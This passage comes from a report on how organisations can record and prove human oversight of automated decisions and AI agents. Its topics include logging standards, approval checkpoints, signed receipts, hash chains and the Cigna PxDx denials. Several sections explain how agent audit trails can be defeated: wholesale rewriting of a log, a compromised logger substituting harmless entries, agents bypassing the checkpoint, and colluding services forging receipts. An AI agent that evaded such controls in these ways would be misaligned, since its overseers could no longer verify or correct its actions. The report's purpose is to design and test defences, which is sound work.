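An analyst has valid authority but no chance to use it if her letters are sent before she starts work. Another analyst may be looking at the application with an hour left to act, but her authority expired the day before.

### Why the criterion is necessary but not sufficient

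Janssen claims only that a record without the typing and the relation cannot answer the question. He says a record that has both is legible but can still be false. Someone may have omitted entries, mislabelled events or compiled the record in bad faith. The person with authority may also have been incompetent or intervened too late.

A complete permission history for the Polish employment advisers would have correctly shown that they could override the algorithm, but not that some managers prohibited them from doing so. Janssen accepts that his criterion covers only what passes through systems that can record it, and a manager's spoken instruction usually doesn't pass through one.

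One could fairly object that Janssen's argument is trivial, because he assumes a log with no information about authority or time and then shows that nobody can recover either from it. He raises a different version of the objection himself, that the criterion would be trivial if the records organisations already keep contained the typing and the relation. Some do, such as payment records that tie a customer's approval to an exact amount and payee. Janssen believes that no current governance framework, by itself, produces an adequate record for his four questions, but he grades this claim as a contestable inference.

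A company may mistakenly treat a complete, unaltered log as proof of oversight. Such a log can still lack the facts needed to show that a person had authority over the action. Collecting more entries of the same kind doesn't help, since a bank that logs ten times as many sent letters still can't tell from them who was on duty.

The claim that a record always needs both features is less secure. When Janssen lists the minimum that a plain log would need for each question, he includes both only for the information barrier. He adds only labels for protected data and only relations for the two authority questions. His plan for testing the criterion also includes determinations that depend on typing but not on a relation. He could reply that a plain log already supplies the missing feature in these cases, because an entry for a sent message connects the message to an address. That seems reasonable,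 but it makes the criterion closer to a checklist of features than to a proven requirement.

A plain log can also settle an individual case. If the software calculated a score at 02:13:00 and sent the letter one second later, the two timestamps alone show that no person had time to stop it. This does not refute Janssen, because his definition requires a procedure that works in every case the question covers. But an applicant has reason to check the times in a poor log before giving up on it.

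Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners, in fields such as data protection and audit, would answer the four questions about the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement over automated decisions. Panel A would get an action log, panel B the log and a graph of where information came from, and panel C a record with both legal labels and relations. Participants could answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Two coders would independently establish the correct answers. If panel A did as well as panel C on questions that depend on relations, Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial.

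The July 2026 version of his report contains no results, and he had not yet recruited the panels. A win for panel C would not be very surprising, since its record contains the facts needed to answer the questions. It would be more useful to learn how often the experts in panel A answer yes or no without those facts, because they might accept a log as proof of oversight when it isn't.

### Facts that are lost unless someone captures them

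In a Futurium discussion titled *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence recommendation from an AI system. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, the confidence score, the model version, the contextual information available, and whether the clinician could have intervened at that moment. Phiri, who has since developed a record-keeping framework for this problem, thinks many organisations can show that an override occurred but far fewer can show the rest.

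Some of these facts are fairly easy to recover. The hospital could find the model version in its history of software updates, unless it was running two versions at once. If the log lacks the confidence score, the hospital could recover it by rerunning the same version on the same scan, provided it has kept both and the system gives the same output each time. Dated entries in the patient file would show which test results had arrived by the time of the decision.

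What appeared on the screen is much harder to recover. Two clinicians could open the same file and see different things because one expanded a panel or a result loaded late for the other. Royce Priem, replying to Phiri in June 2026, argued that such facts exist only at the moment of the decision, and that later documentation cannot restore them if nothing captured them then.

Priem puts the possibility of intervening in the same class, which is only partly right. The hospital could use a duty roster, a permission history and the time treatment began to work out much about whether the clinician could still change course. It could not learn from these sources whether the override button was responding or whether the system had logged the clinician out. So the hospital can reconstruct slow-changing facts if it keeps their history, but it has to record short-lived ones as they happen.

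The hospital can ask the clinician for reasons six months later, but by then the clinician knows how the patient fared. In the same discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki warned that people can rewrite a rationale to match the outcome. He proposed recording four things at the time of the decision: the question the clinician had to decide, what the clinician was trying to achieve, the limits of the clinician's authority (including whether the action was still reversible), and the reasoning, with the alternatives considered and any remaining doubts.

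Stating an aim every time is a lot to ask of a busy clinician, or of a credit analyst with 90 applications in her queue, and people who have to do it will probably start pasting in the same sentence. A short reason written at the time should provide most of the benefit. Remy Wehrung suggested that monitoring software could capture the context automatically, which would help with screens, versions and times. But as Shiraki pointed out, software cannot supply the content of a person's decision if nobody captured it.

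### A completed record

Nine fields cover the facts required by Janssen's two authority questions and the clinician example. The table shows these fields for the refused applicant under two schedules. In both, she applies for €8,000 and the system scores her at 02:13 on 14 March 2028. The analyst, here called Keller, starts work at nine.

| Field | Letters leave at noon | Letters leave at six |
|---|---|---|
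| Proposed action | Refuse a loan of €8,000 to applicant 3107 and send the refusal letter | The same |
| System version | Scoring model 4.2, with a cut-off of 520 | The same |
| What the person saw | Score of 480, monthly income of €2,100, two missed card payments, and a payslip that Keller opened at 10:42 | Nothing |
| Identity | M. Keller, credit analyst | Nobody on duty |
| Source and limits of authority | The credit director's delegation of 1 February lets Keller reverse refusals of up to €10,000; in force at 10:46 | The same delegation, in force but with Keller off duty |
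| Intervention window | 09:00 to 12:00, with 40 refusals in the queue | 02:13 to 06:00, with no analyst present |
| Choice | Keller confirmed the refusal at 10:46 | None |
| Reason | Repayments affordable only with overtime, which the employer has not confirmed | Score below the cut-off; no human reason |
| Executed action | Letter sent at 12:00, as proposed | Letter sent at 06:00, as proposed |

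The record for the six o'clock schedule is as complete as the other one, and it shows that nobody could have stopped the refusal before the letter left. The bank may not want to produce it, but it would give the applicant a definite answer, whereas the Dutch tax authority could not say whether people had been involved in some of its selections. A form that requires a name in every identity field would push the bank towards inventing a reviewer.

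The fields also have to refer to each other. If the entry for Keller's choice reads "approved, 10:46" without the application number, an inspector cannot tell which refusal she approved. The label must also name the decision, since an entry reading "released the letter" would not record a decision about the loan.

Removing one field at a time from the noon record shows what each contributes. Without the **proposed action**, the record would show that Keller approved something at 10:46, but not whether it was the refusal, the wording of the letter or a request for another payslip.

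The **system version** has less to do with authority. Suppose the software company announces in May that model 4.2 ignored overtime pay. Without a record of the version, the bank can't tell whether the fault affected this applicant's score, but it can still prove that Keller had the power to reverse the refusal.

If the bank deletes its record of what Keller saw, nobody can establish whether she had a chance to notice a mistake. For example, the file might have included another customer's debts, either in plain view or three screens away.

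If the record omits the analyst's **identity**, the bank can show that its analysts are allowed to reverse refusals, but not that an analyst made this choice. It also cannot look up her training or ask her about the case. A staff number works as well as a name if the bank keeps a list matching numbers to names, and it avoids showing her name to everyone who reads the log.

Without the **source and limits of authority**, no one can answer Janssen's question about delegated authority from the record. A clerk authorized only to release letters might have clicked the same button at 10:46 and left the same traces.

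The **intervention window** can be partly recovered in this case. Keller made her choice at 10:46 and the letter left at noon, so she evidently acted in time. But under the six o'clock schedule nobody makes a choice that could be timed, so without a recorded window an inspector could not tell whether anyone had the chance to make one. The same problem arises whenever a person monitors a system and lets it continue. The field therefore matters most for actions in which nobody intervened, which are usually the great majority.

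Without the **choice**, nobody can tell Keller's agreement from her silence if the system sends letters by default.

If the **reason** is missing, the bank can still prove that Keller had authority and made a choice. But it cannot tell the applicant what counted against her besides the score, or give a court much evidence that Keller contributed her own judgment. Even a recorded reason, such as a sentence about overtime, may not show real thought.

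Finally, without the **executed action**, a reader can't tell whether the choice had any effect. If Keller had reversed the refusal but the letter system had sent it anyway, the other eight fields would still describe a successful intervention.

An organisation that only needs to show that authority existed needs four of the nine fields: the proposed action, the person's identity, the source and limits of authority, and the intervention window. Those four might be enough for a routine step that nobody expects a person to review, such as fetching a credit report, but the bank would want all nine for the refusal itself.

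### What the logging standards cover

Two AI system logging standards in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, will influence what providers log under Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and provides the mapping that creates a presumption of compliance.

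CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an international draft released for comment in November 2025, defines some useful terms for human authority. A "controller" is an authorised human or other external agent that monitors a system's output and corrects it. "Transfer of control" means handing over the means of doing this, such as a switch, and does not entail using them. This closely matches the difference between having an opportunity to intervene and taking it. However, a controller can be software, so an entry recording that a controller took over at nine does not show that a person did.

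Human oversight is one of the draft's three categories of logging triggers, along with system operation and automated monitoring. The draft gives a user's override as an example of an event, but leaves providers to select the relevant events according to risk. Judging by the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the information to log is mostly about faults. It includes error codes, failed operations and recovery steps, plus timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

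The European draft, prEN 18229-1, also concentrates on the system. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. But it also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a provider could log that a review due by noon never took place. This would help with the silent cases, which are hard to prove. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft says the provider must plan for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could help an applicant who complains after six months, if a refused loan counts as irreversible harm.

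Set against the nine fields, the two drafts cover the system's side of the record better than the person's:

| Field | Coverage in the logging drafts |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Logs can include outputs and decisions |
| System version | The logs should let an authority verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market |
| What the person saw | No specific field, though screenshots appear as an example of a log entry |
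| Identity | User IDs where privacy permits; the people involved in review for remote biometric identification |
| Source and limits of authority | A controller must be authorised, but there is no specific field for who authorised it or within what limits |
| Intervention window | Timestamps and a definition of transfer of control, but no specific field for the time left |
| Choice | Overrides can be events; agreement has no specific entry |
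| Reason | People can add annotations |
| Executed action | Logs can include actions the system took |

Much of this is optional, because the international draft mostly describes what logs "can" include. A provider that follows both drafts might give the bank a good record of an override. But the bank would probably have to rely on its own permission history, rosters and letter schedule to show the source of Keller's authority and how much time she had left.

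Neither standard appears to have been published yet. Smith reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and StandICT.eu's page on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also list it at that stage. The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development.

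CEN and CENELEC had wanted the standards supporting the Act to be available by the last quarter of 2026. Catalogue entries list publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European logging standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international logging standard. If the standards are published on those dates, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months to adapt their logs before the duties for high-risk systems begin.

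## How can a system be built to produce such records?

The most reliable design blocks an AI agent from carrying out a consequential action until the system has saved a record of who or what allowed it. An organisation can do this by placing a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it acts on. Cryptography can then expose later changes to the records, although it cannot show that they were true or complete when they were saved.

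### One change to a credit limit

Suppose the bank also uses an agent to manage credit cards. At 10:15 on 5 June 2028, the agent proposes to cut customer 4471's limit from €5,000 to €2,000 because she has missed payments on another loan.

The bank needs a **register** of who may authorise what, and until when. One entry lets Keller, the credit analyst, approve changes of up to €5,000 until 31 December. Another lets the agent change limits by up to €500 on its own.

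*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) offers a good model for the agent's entry. In its framework, AgentBound, a person signs a "standing delegation" that specifies the agent, the most it may do, how often it runs and when the delegation expires. The agent cannot act on this delegation directly. Before each run, the software derives from it a short-lived permission that refers to the version of the owner's rules then in force. If the credit director tightens the rules on Monday, Tuesday's run follows the new rules without a new delegation. The bank could record Keller's authority in much the same way. It should keep the old version of any entry it changes.

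The **checkpoint** compares the proposal with the register and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. A cut of €3,000 exceeds the agent's own limit, so the checkpoint refers it to Keller. AgentBound combines three separate judgments, based on the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does to the target system. It applies the strictest of the three, so Keller's approval could not authorize an action that the delegation forbids.

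*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such checkpoints, adds two more outcomes. The checkpoint can change the action's details, or defer the action when it lacks the information to decide. Deferral would suit a case where the bank is still waiting for the other lender to confirm the missed payments. By default, the checkpoint must refuse a deferred action if the time limit passes without an answer.

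The system also needs a rule for what happens when the checkpoint cannot save its record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied Oathpost, a checkpoint that saves each decision before announcing it and gives no decision if saving fails. Without a decision, the software that carries out the agent's actions either blocks the action or lets it run and notes the gap, depending on a setting. The default is to let it run, so a bank that wants to block unrecorded actions has to change the setting.

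Keller now needs a **display** of the proposed action. The checkpoint should generate it from the data the card system will receive, including the customer, the old and new limits, and the time of the change. If the agent wrote the description instead, she might approve a "routine limit adjustment" without learning that it was €3,000. Errico requires the approver to have access to the action's full context, which here would include the missed payments. The bank should save the display too.

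### Signing exactly what Keller approved

Keller approves the cut at 10:21. The bank can use a hash and a digital signature to tie her approval to this action and no other.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, the function used in most of these designs, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing €2,000 to €2,001 in the input gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

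A digital signature uses two linked keys. Keller's device holds a private key, which it uses to sign the hash of the action. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the hash, but cannot use the public key to sign anything.

The software first has to write the action in a fixed format, because even a stray space would change the hash. It then hashes the text and has Keller's device sign the hash together with the time and an expiry date. If the agent later tries to set the limit at €1,000, the hash will differ and her approval will not match. EU payment law similarly links a customer's approval to the exact amount and payee.

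Gabbay (2026) explains in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that the signature certifies only that the sender knew a certain key, and cannot prove that an action is correct or complies with a policy. If a colleague used Keller's unlocked computer, the signature would be just as valid.

Approval records of this quality are still uncommon. In October 2026, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run agents, and found that none produces an approval record a third party can verify (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

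Just before the card system changes the limit, the checkpoint makes a **final check**. It hashes the instruction that is about to run and compares the result with the hash Keller signed. It also marks her approval as used, so the agent cannot reuse it next month. Shaw cites a draft internet standard that requires the system to save this mark before allowing the action.

The checkpoint then issues an **action receipt**, a signed record of the action, the rule or person that allowed it, and its result. It can hold the fields from Keller's earlier loan record, plus the hash and her signature. The receipt should describe the rules as they stood when the decision took effect. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents on a local machine, copies the references to the policy and the action from the record made at that time and never works them out again from the current policy file. Otherwise,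 a receipt issued in September could attach September's rules to a decision made in June.

Finally, the receipt needs a **link to the design documentation** in force at the time. The bank can include the version number and hash of its oversight procedure, the provider's instructions for use and the register. AgentBound's receipts do this for the agent's delegation and the owner's rules. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies the idea to software. An agent that must make a calculation can prove that it ran code matching a registered, audited hash.

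The procedure in force in June required a person to approve any change above €500, and the receipt linked to it identifies who approved this one. If the bank rewrites the procedure in August, the new text will not match the hash in the June receipt, so the bank cannot pass it off as the June version.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A signature protects one receipt. To protect the order of the receipts and the links between them, a system can put them in a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

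hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Oathpost uses this formula with SHA-256.

A toy hash function makes the effect easy to check by hand. Suppose each record contains only a new credit limit. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the limit, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. With h₀ = 1, the hashes are:

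- h₁: 7 × 1 + 1,500 = 1,507, remainder 93
- h₂: 7 × 93 + 2,000 = 2,651, remainder 25
- h₃: 7 × 25 + 4,000 = 4,175, remainder 34

Customer 4471's cut is the second record. If someone later changes the amount to €3,000 to make the cut look milder, but leaves the stored hashes alone, an inspector who recalculates the chain will get hashes that don't match the stored ones, starting at that record.

| Record | New limit | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
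|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,500 | 93 | 93 |
| 2 | €3,000 (originally €2,000) | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | €4,000 | 34 | 65 |

Replacing the 25 with 15 would not hide the change, because the third record's hash would still be wrong. The toy function would be useless in practice, because a limit of €3,101 gives the same remainder as €3,000. With SHA-256, a forger has no practical way to find another input with the same hash.

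### What the chain cannot prove

The bank keeps the whole chain, so it can rewrite all of it. In the toy example, it could change the second limit to €3,000 and replace the last two hashes with 15 and 65, and the chain would still pass every check. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a recording system called PunkGo and acknowledges that somebody with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) notes a similar limit in an authorisation gateway for agents, where a rewrite of the entire audit database is detectable only if somebody outside holds the latest hash.

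A chain can also lose its newest records and still pass verification, because the remaining records fit together. Shaw demonstrated this by crashing a database that was set to confirm records before writing them to disk. Over five runs, the system lost seven decisions that it had announced, and every chain still passed verification. Shaw also tested the normal setting, which waits for the disk, under 13 kinds of failure, including crashes, network breaks and full storage. No announced decision was missing in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. This is good evidence for saving each decision before announcing it, although all the tests ran on one laptop and assumed an honest operator.

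Shaw could count the lost decisions only because the test program kept its own list of the answers it had received. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for outside records, citing a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) measures separately whether a log includes each action and whether it keeps enough fields to reconstruct that action, since a log can do the first without the second. It counts approvals and delegations among the actions to record.

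A chain also does not guarantee that its contents are true. If an administrator's script approves the cut under Keller's name, the chain will preserve the false entry just as it would a real one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives the example of a compromised logging system that suppresses the real message and records a harmless substitute. Every later check would succeed because the substitute has not changed since it was recorded.

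### Time-stamps from outside

The bank can guard against wholesale rewriting by regularly sending its latest hash to somebody it does not control. Brömme's options include a time-stamping service, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from, and a blockchain. If the bank had sent out the hash 34 at eleven o'clock, its rewritten chain ending in 65 would not match. The outsider receives only the hash, not the customer's data.

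A time-stamp proves that the record existed by a certain moment, but not when Keller approved the cut or whether the record is true. The newest records also remain unprotected until the next time-stamp. Oathpost periodically seals its records with signed checkpoints, and in Shaw's tests several hundred records at a time sometimes had not yet been sealed. To shorten this gap, the bank could time-stamp its chain every few minutes or immediately after an important approval.

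Many systems arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, which makes it easier to check one record. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that a record belongs to a tree of 10,000, the bank needs to supply only 14 other hashes, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is the first power of two above 10,000. At 32 bytes each, they take up 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports for PunkGo. Customer 4471 could check her own receipt against a time-stamped tree without seeing anyone else's, whereas with a simple chain she would have to work through many other customers' records.

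### Receipts from the receiving system

The bank's evidence would be stronger if another organisation confirmed what happened. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service an agent calls provides this confirmation. The service checks the agent's permission, carries out or refuses the request, and signs a receipt with its own key. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes the encrypted version in a public log. The agent and the company that runs it never hold the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt.

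If a separate company processes the bank's cards, its receipt could show that it received an instruction at 10:22 to set the limit at €2,000 and carried it out. If the bank runs its own card system, the receipt comes from another department of the bank. This receipt still helps guard against a faulty agent, but much less against a bank that wants to hide something.

The card processor receives only the instruction and no information about Keller, so its receipt proves what the agent did but not that a person had authority over it. Sello lets the service add its own fields, so the bank could send a hash of Keller's approval with the instruction, and the processor could copy the hash into the receipt. An inspector could then match the receipt to the approval, though the processor would still not be vouching for the approval itself.

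Figuera acknowledges the other gaps. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the agent's operator to issue false ones. A public log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and those ten would pass every check. The biggest practical problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and none were issuing them when Figuera published the proposal in May 2026.

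### Counting what the records missed

The bank can look for missing receipts by comparing them with a record kept for another purpose. Suppose its card ledger shows 20,000 limit changes over a month, and the checkpoint issued 19,996 receipts for completed changes. If each receipt matches a different change, four changes have no receipt. An employee may have edited the ledger directly, the system may have lost some receipts, or the agent may have reached the ledger without going through the checkpoint.

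The bank should compare totals and also match each change to its receipt, using a number that appears in both the receipt and the ledger. If five changes have no receipt and one receipt belongs to a change that never happened, the totals differ by four even though there are six errors. Receipts without changes do occur. In Shaw's tests, the system recorded 287 decisions that never reached the software that had asked for them, and another 4,548 that arrived after that software would normally have stopped waiting. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot treat a record as proof that the action ran.

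The ledger is a good check because the bank has other reasons to keep it accurate. Customers see their limits, and some will complain if a limit is wrong. But the ledger contains only changes that took effect, so checking against it cannot reveal a missing record of a refused proposal or of an email the agent sent.

Some agents act through several systems that share no numbering, so nobody knows how many actions to expect. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that researchers use to count hidden populations. It compares the logs with the end state, meaning the changes that are still visible when the work is finished:

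missing ≈ (actions only in the logs × actions only in the end state) ÷ actions in both

Suppose the bank finds 18,000 actions in both places, 1,200 only in the logs and 600 only in the end state. The estimate is 1,200 × 600 ÷ 18,000 = 40 actions that appear in neither.

Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forward the logs. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were missing from every log. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. If the 23 discarded runs are counted as failures, the result is 269 of 300, slightly below the 90% standard Theodoro had set. Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because an interruption tended to disrupt both logs at once.

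The method assumes that the actions missing from the logs are as visible in the end state as the logged ones, which can easily be false. If the agent cuts a limit at ten and restores it at noon, the end state shows no change. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show, the interval contained the true number less than a fifth of the time, and nothing in the result indicated the error. Customer 4471 also could not learn from an estimate of 40 missing actions whether hers was among them. The bank is much better off numbering every change in the ledger.

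### What four published designs record about people

The designs differ considerably in how much they record about people, and there is little testing behind any of them.

| Design | What it records about people | What the author tested |
|---|---|---|
| AARM, by Errico | The person the agent acts for and the permissions in force; if someone approves, their identity, decision and time | Nothing; it is a specification |
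| Sello, by Figuera | No approver; the service can add its own fields | Speed of creating and checking receipts, with a simulated public log |
| AgentBound, by Kaul and colleagues | The delegation and rules in force, and whether the action needs human approval; the example receipt names no approver | Nothing yet; they describe a benchmark and leave the results for later |
| Black Box, by Brömme | Hashes of the approval request and the decision, with links to authenticated identities | Nothing; it is a proposed architecture |

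AARM comes closest to recording human authority. An AARM receipt for the credit limit would have to name Keller, record her decision and when she made it, and carry a signature that an inspector can check offline. It would also include the information the checkpoint had gathered by then. But the required fields do not include Keller's own reason or a copy of her screen.

The Black Box could preserve what the screen showed if the bank stores the approval request exactly as Keller saw it. An inspector could then hash the stored request and compare the result with the hash held outside the bank. Brömme's design is therefore a useful addition to AARM, because Errico specifies what to record and Brömme mainly specifies how to protect it.

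AgentBound provides better evidence of which rules applied than of who applied them. An inspector can use its receipts to rerun a decision under the rules in force at the time and see whether the agent needed approval. The agent and the AgentBound service sign the receipt, but the design does not require the approver's signature. If the example receipt were for customer 4471, it would show that a human had to approve the cut, but not that Keller approved it.

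The four designs barely cover people who monitor an agent without approving each action. None requires the receipt to record who was on duty or how long that person had to intervene. For a €300 cut that the agent is allowed to make by itself, the checkpoint could add the name of the analyst on duty to the receipt and hold the change for two hours. The receipt would then show an inspector when the intervention window started and ended, even if the analyst did nothing.

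Tests of Sello show that signing is fast, but they don't show that the receipts help settle disputes. There is better evidence that records can be saved and protected. It comes from Shaw's tests and from Zhang's, in which PunkGo resisted attempts by an ordinary agent to alter the recorded history or exceed its own permissions. The bank can therefore be reasonably confident in the storage, but it would have to find out whether an inspector can reconstruct Keller's authority from the stored records.

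### Cost and retention

Creating these records takes modest computing power at the scale of a bank's lending decisions. In Shaw's tests, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision at low load. One customer organisation could still make a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a laptop, so 20,000 decisions would take less than six minutes. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt of 467 bytes, so 20,000 receipts would need about nine seconds of computing and about 9.3 megabytes of storage. The saved displays and documents would take up much more space.

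Refusing to act without a record also interrupts the bank's service, because the agent has to stop when the database fails. A short delay does little harm if the action is cutting a credit limit, but it could be expensive if the action is blocking a stolen card. For card blocks, the bank might sensibly let the agent proceed and note that the record is missing.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for many disputes. Besides the receipts, the bank has to keep whatever an inspector needs to interpret them, including old public keys, past versions of the register and the design documentation. If it loses the June oversight procedure, the hash in the receipt will show only that some document existed. Encryption creates a similar risk, because if a Sello user loses the private key, all of that user's past receipts become permanently unreadable.

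### Erasing personal data

Deleting one record from a hash chain makes the later hashes fail, so a chain can conflict with a customer's right under data protection law to have personal data erased. That right has exceptions, such as data the bank must keep by law, but the bank must still be able to delete a record when no exception applies.

Kodathala's gateway can erase a customer's data without breaking the chain of records. It encrypts the contents of each record, and to erase the data it clears the encrypted contents and leaves the rest of the entry in place. The same approach works in other systems if the chain covers a hash of the contents, because the hash can remain after the contents are deleted.

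The remaining hash can still reveal what was erased. Credit limits tend to be round numbers, so someone could hash every likely limit for customer 4471 and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the contents. An erased receipt can't be used to settle a complaint, so the bank should wait until the period for complaints has passed before erasing it.

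Anything the bank sends outside is harder to take back. Brömme recommends keeping personal data out of the blockchain and sending only hashes, but leaves open how to handle retention and legally required deletion. Sello encrypts its receipts, but the public log still shows which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same agent permission. A bank that used one permission per customer would therefore reveal how often its agent acted on each account. It could avoid this by using the same permission for many customers.

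### Watching the reviewers

The same records let the bank watch its staff. A manager could work out from Keller's receipts how many cases she handles per hour, how long she spends on each and how often she disagrees with the agent. If the bank used these figures to set targets, she would have a reason to approve faster or, like the Polish employment advisers, to avoid overrides.

Brömme warns against recording every event, because this costs more, adds noise and exposes private information, and recommends choosing what to record according to risk. For reviewers, this means saving what Keller saw, what she decided and when, without tracking her mouse or filming her face. It also means keeping fuller records for a €3,000 cut than for a €50 one.

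The bank can also limit who sees the records. If the receipts carry staff numbers, a department that does not manage the analysts could hold the list that matches them to names. Managers could receive figures for the whole team, while an auditor could look up Keller's name when a customer complains. Keller would still feel some pressure, because she would know that any of her decisions might be examined later. But some pressure is inherent in accountability, which the customer whose limit she cut can fairly expect.

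## Does a recorded approval show that a person used judgment?

A recorded approval rarely shows by itself that a person used judgment, because someone who reads a file carefully and someone who clicks through a queue can leave the same entry. An organisation can learn more by testing whether its reviewers notice wrong recommendations, but this requires evidence from many cases. Records can also count against an organisation if they suggest its reviewers had almost no time to think, as happened to the American health insurer Cigna.

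### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a process Cigna used to review claims for payment. Software compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who signed off on denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

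These denials carried a doctor's signature. One patient, himself a physician, received a letter saying Cigna would not pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The doctor who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The first letter showed who had made the decision and what she decided, but not whether she had considered the claim.

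Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. Patients sued in California in July 2023. Cigna said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and the allegation about the 1.2 seconds, but admitted using the process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

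Cigna explained its position more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the scientific literature.

This defence is partly reasonable. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, comparing two codes may take only a few seconds, and the people who wrote the policy have already done most of the thinking. But according to ProPublica, the doctor who signed the vitamin D letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had about 9.5 seconds for each. So even if the disputed average is wrong, she can't have studied many patients' histories, though she may have compared the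 codes.

Cigna also argued that it had kept its promise to have a medical director decide what was medically necessary, because its doctors approved the denials. The judge rejected this reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The insurance plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves such denials for licensed health professionals, and the judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage of the case, he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that the doctors had actually taken 1.2 seconds.

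A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six patients. Those three patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the court found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims, and they could no longer sue over it.

The court also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, so the surviving claims are more about how Cigna reached its decisions than about whether each treatment was covered. A patient could lose the argument about coverage and still show that no doctor had really decided her case.

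Another patient dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the patients file their request to represent a wider class of policyholders by 29 October. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. It will probably be a year or more before any court decides what the doctors did.

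### Experiments on reviewers

Reviewers with plenty of time may still defer to a machine. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) report a randomised crossover laboratory study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in MRI scans of 200 knees, each working both with and without AI. The AI improved the clinicians' performance overall, but the researchers attributed 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with its help to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of experience.

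The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes, not of all diagnoses. If a clinician made 20 mistakes in 200 diagnoses, about nine would be due to automation bias, and the AI might have prevented more than nine others. A hospital could therefore sensibly keep using the AI, but it couldn't treat a clinician's signature under the AI's diagnosis as good evidence that the clinician would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

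Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this result as an example of the AI Act's requirement on automation bias failing in practice. That goes too far, because the study did not test overseers whom a company had trained and assigned under the Act. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues more broadly and more convincingly that although outsiders can see that a company appointed and trained someone, such procedure is "a poor proxy" for the ability to override a system.

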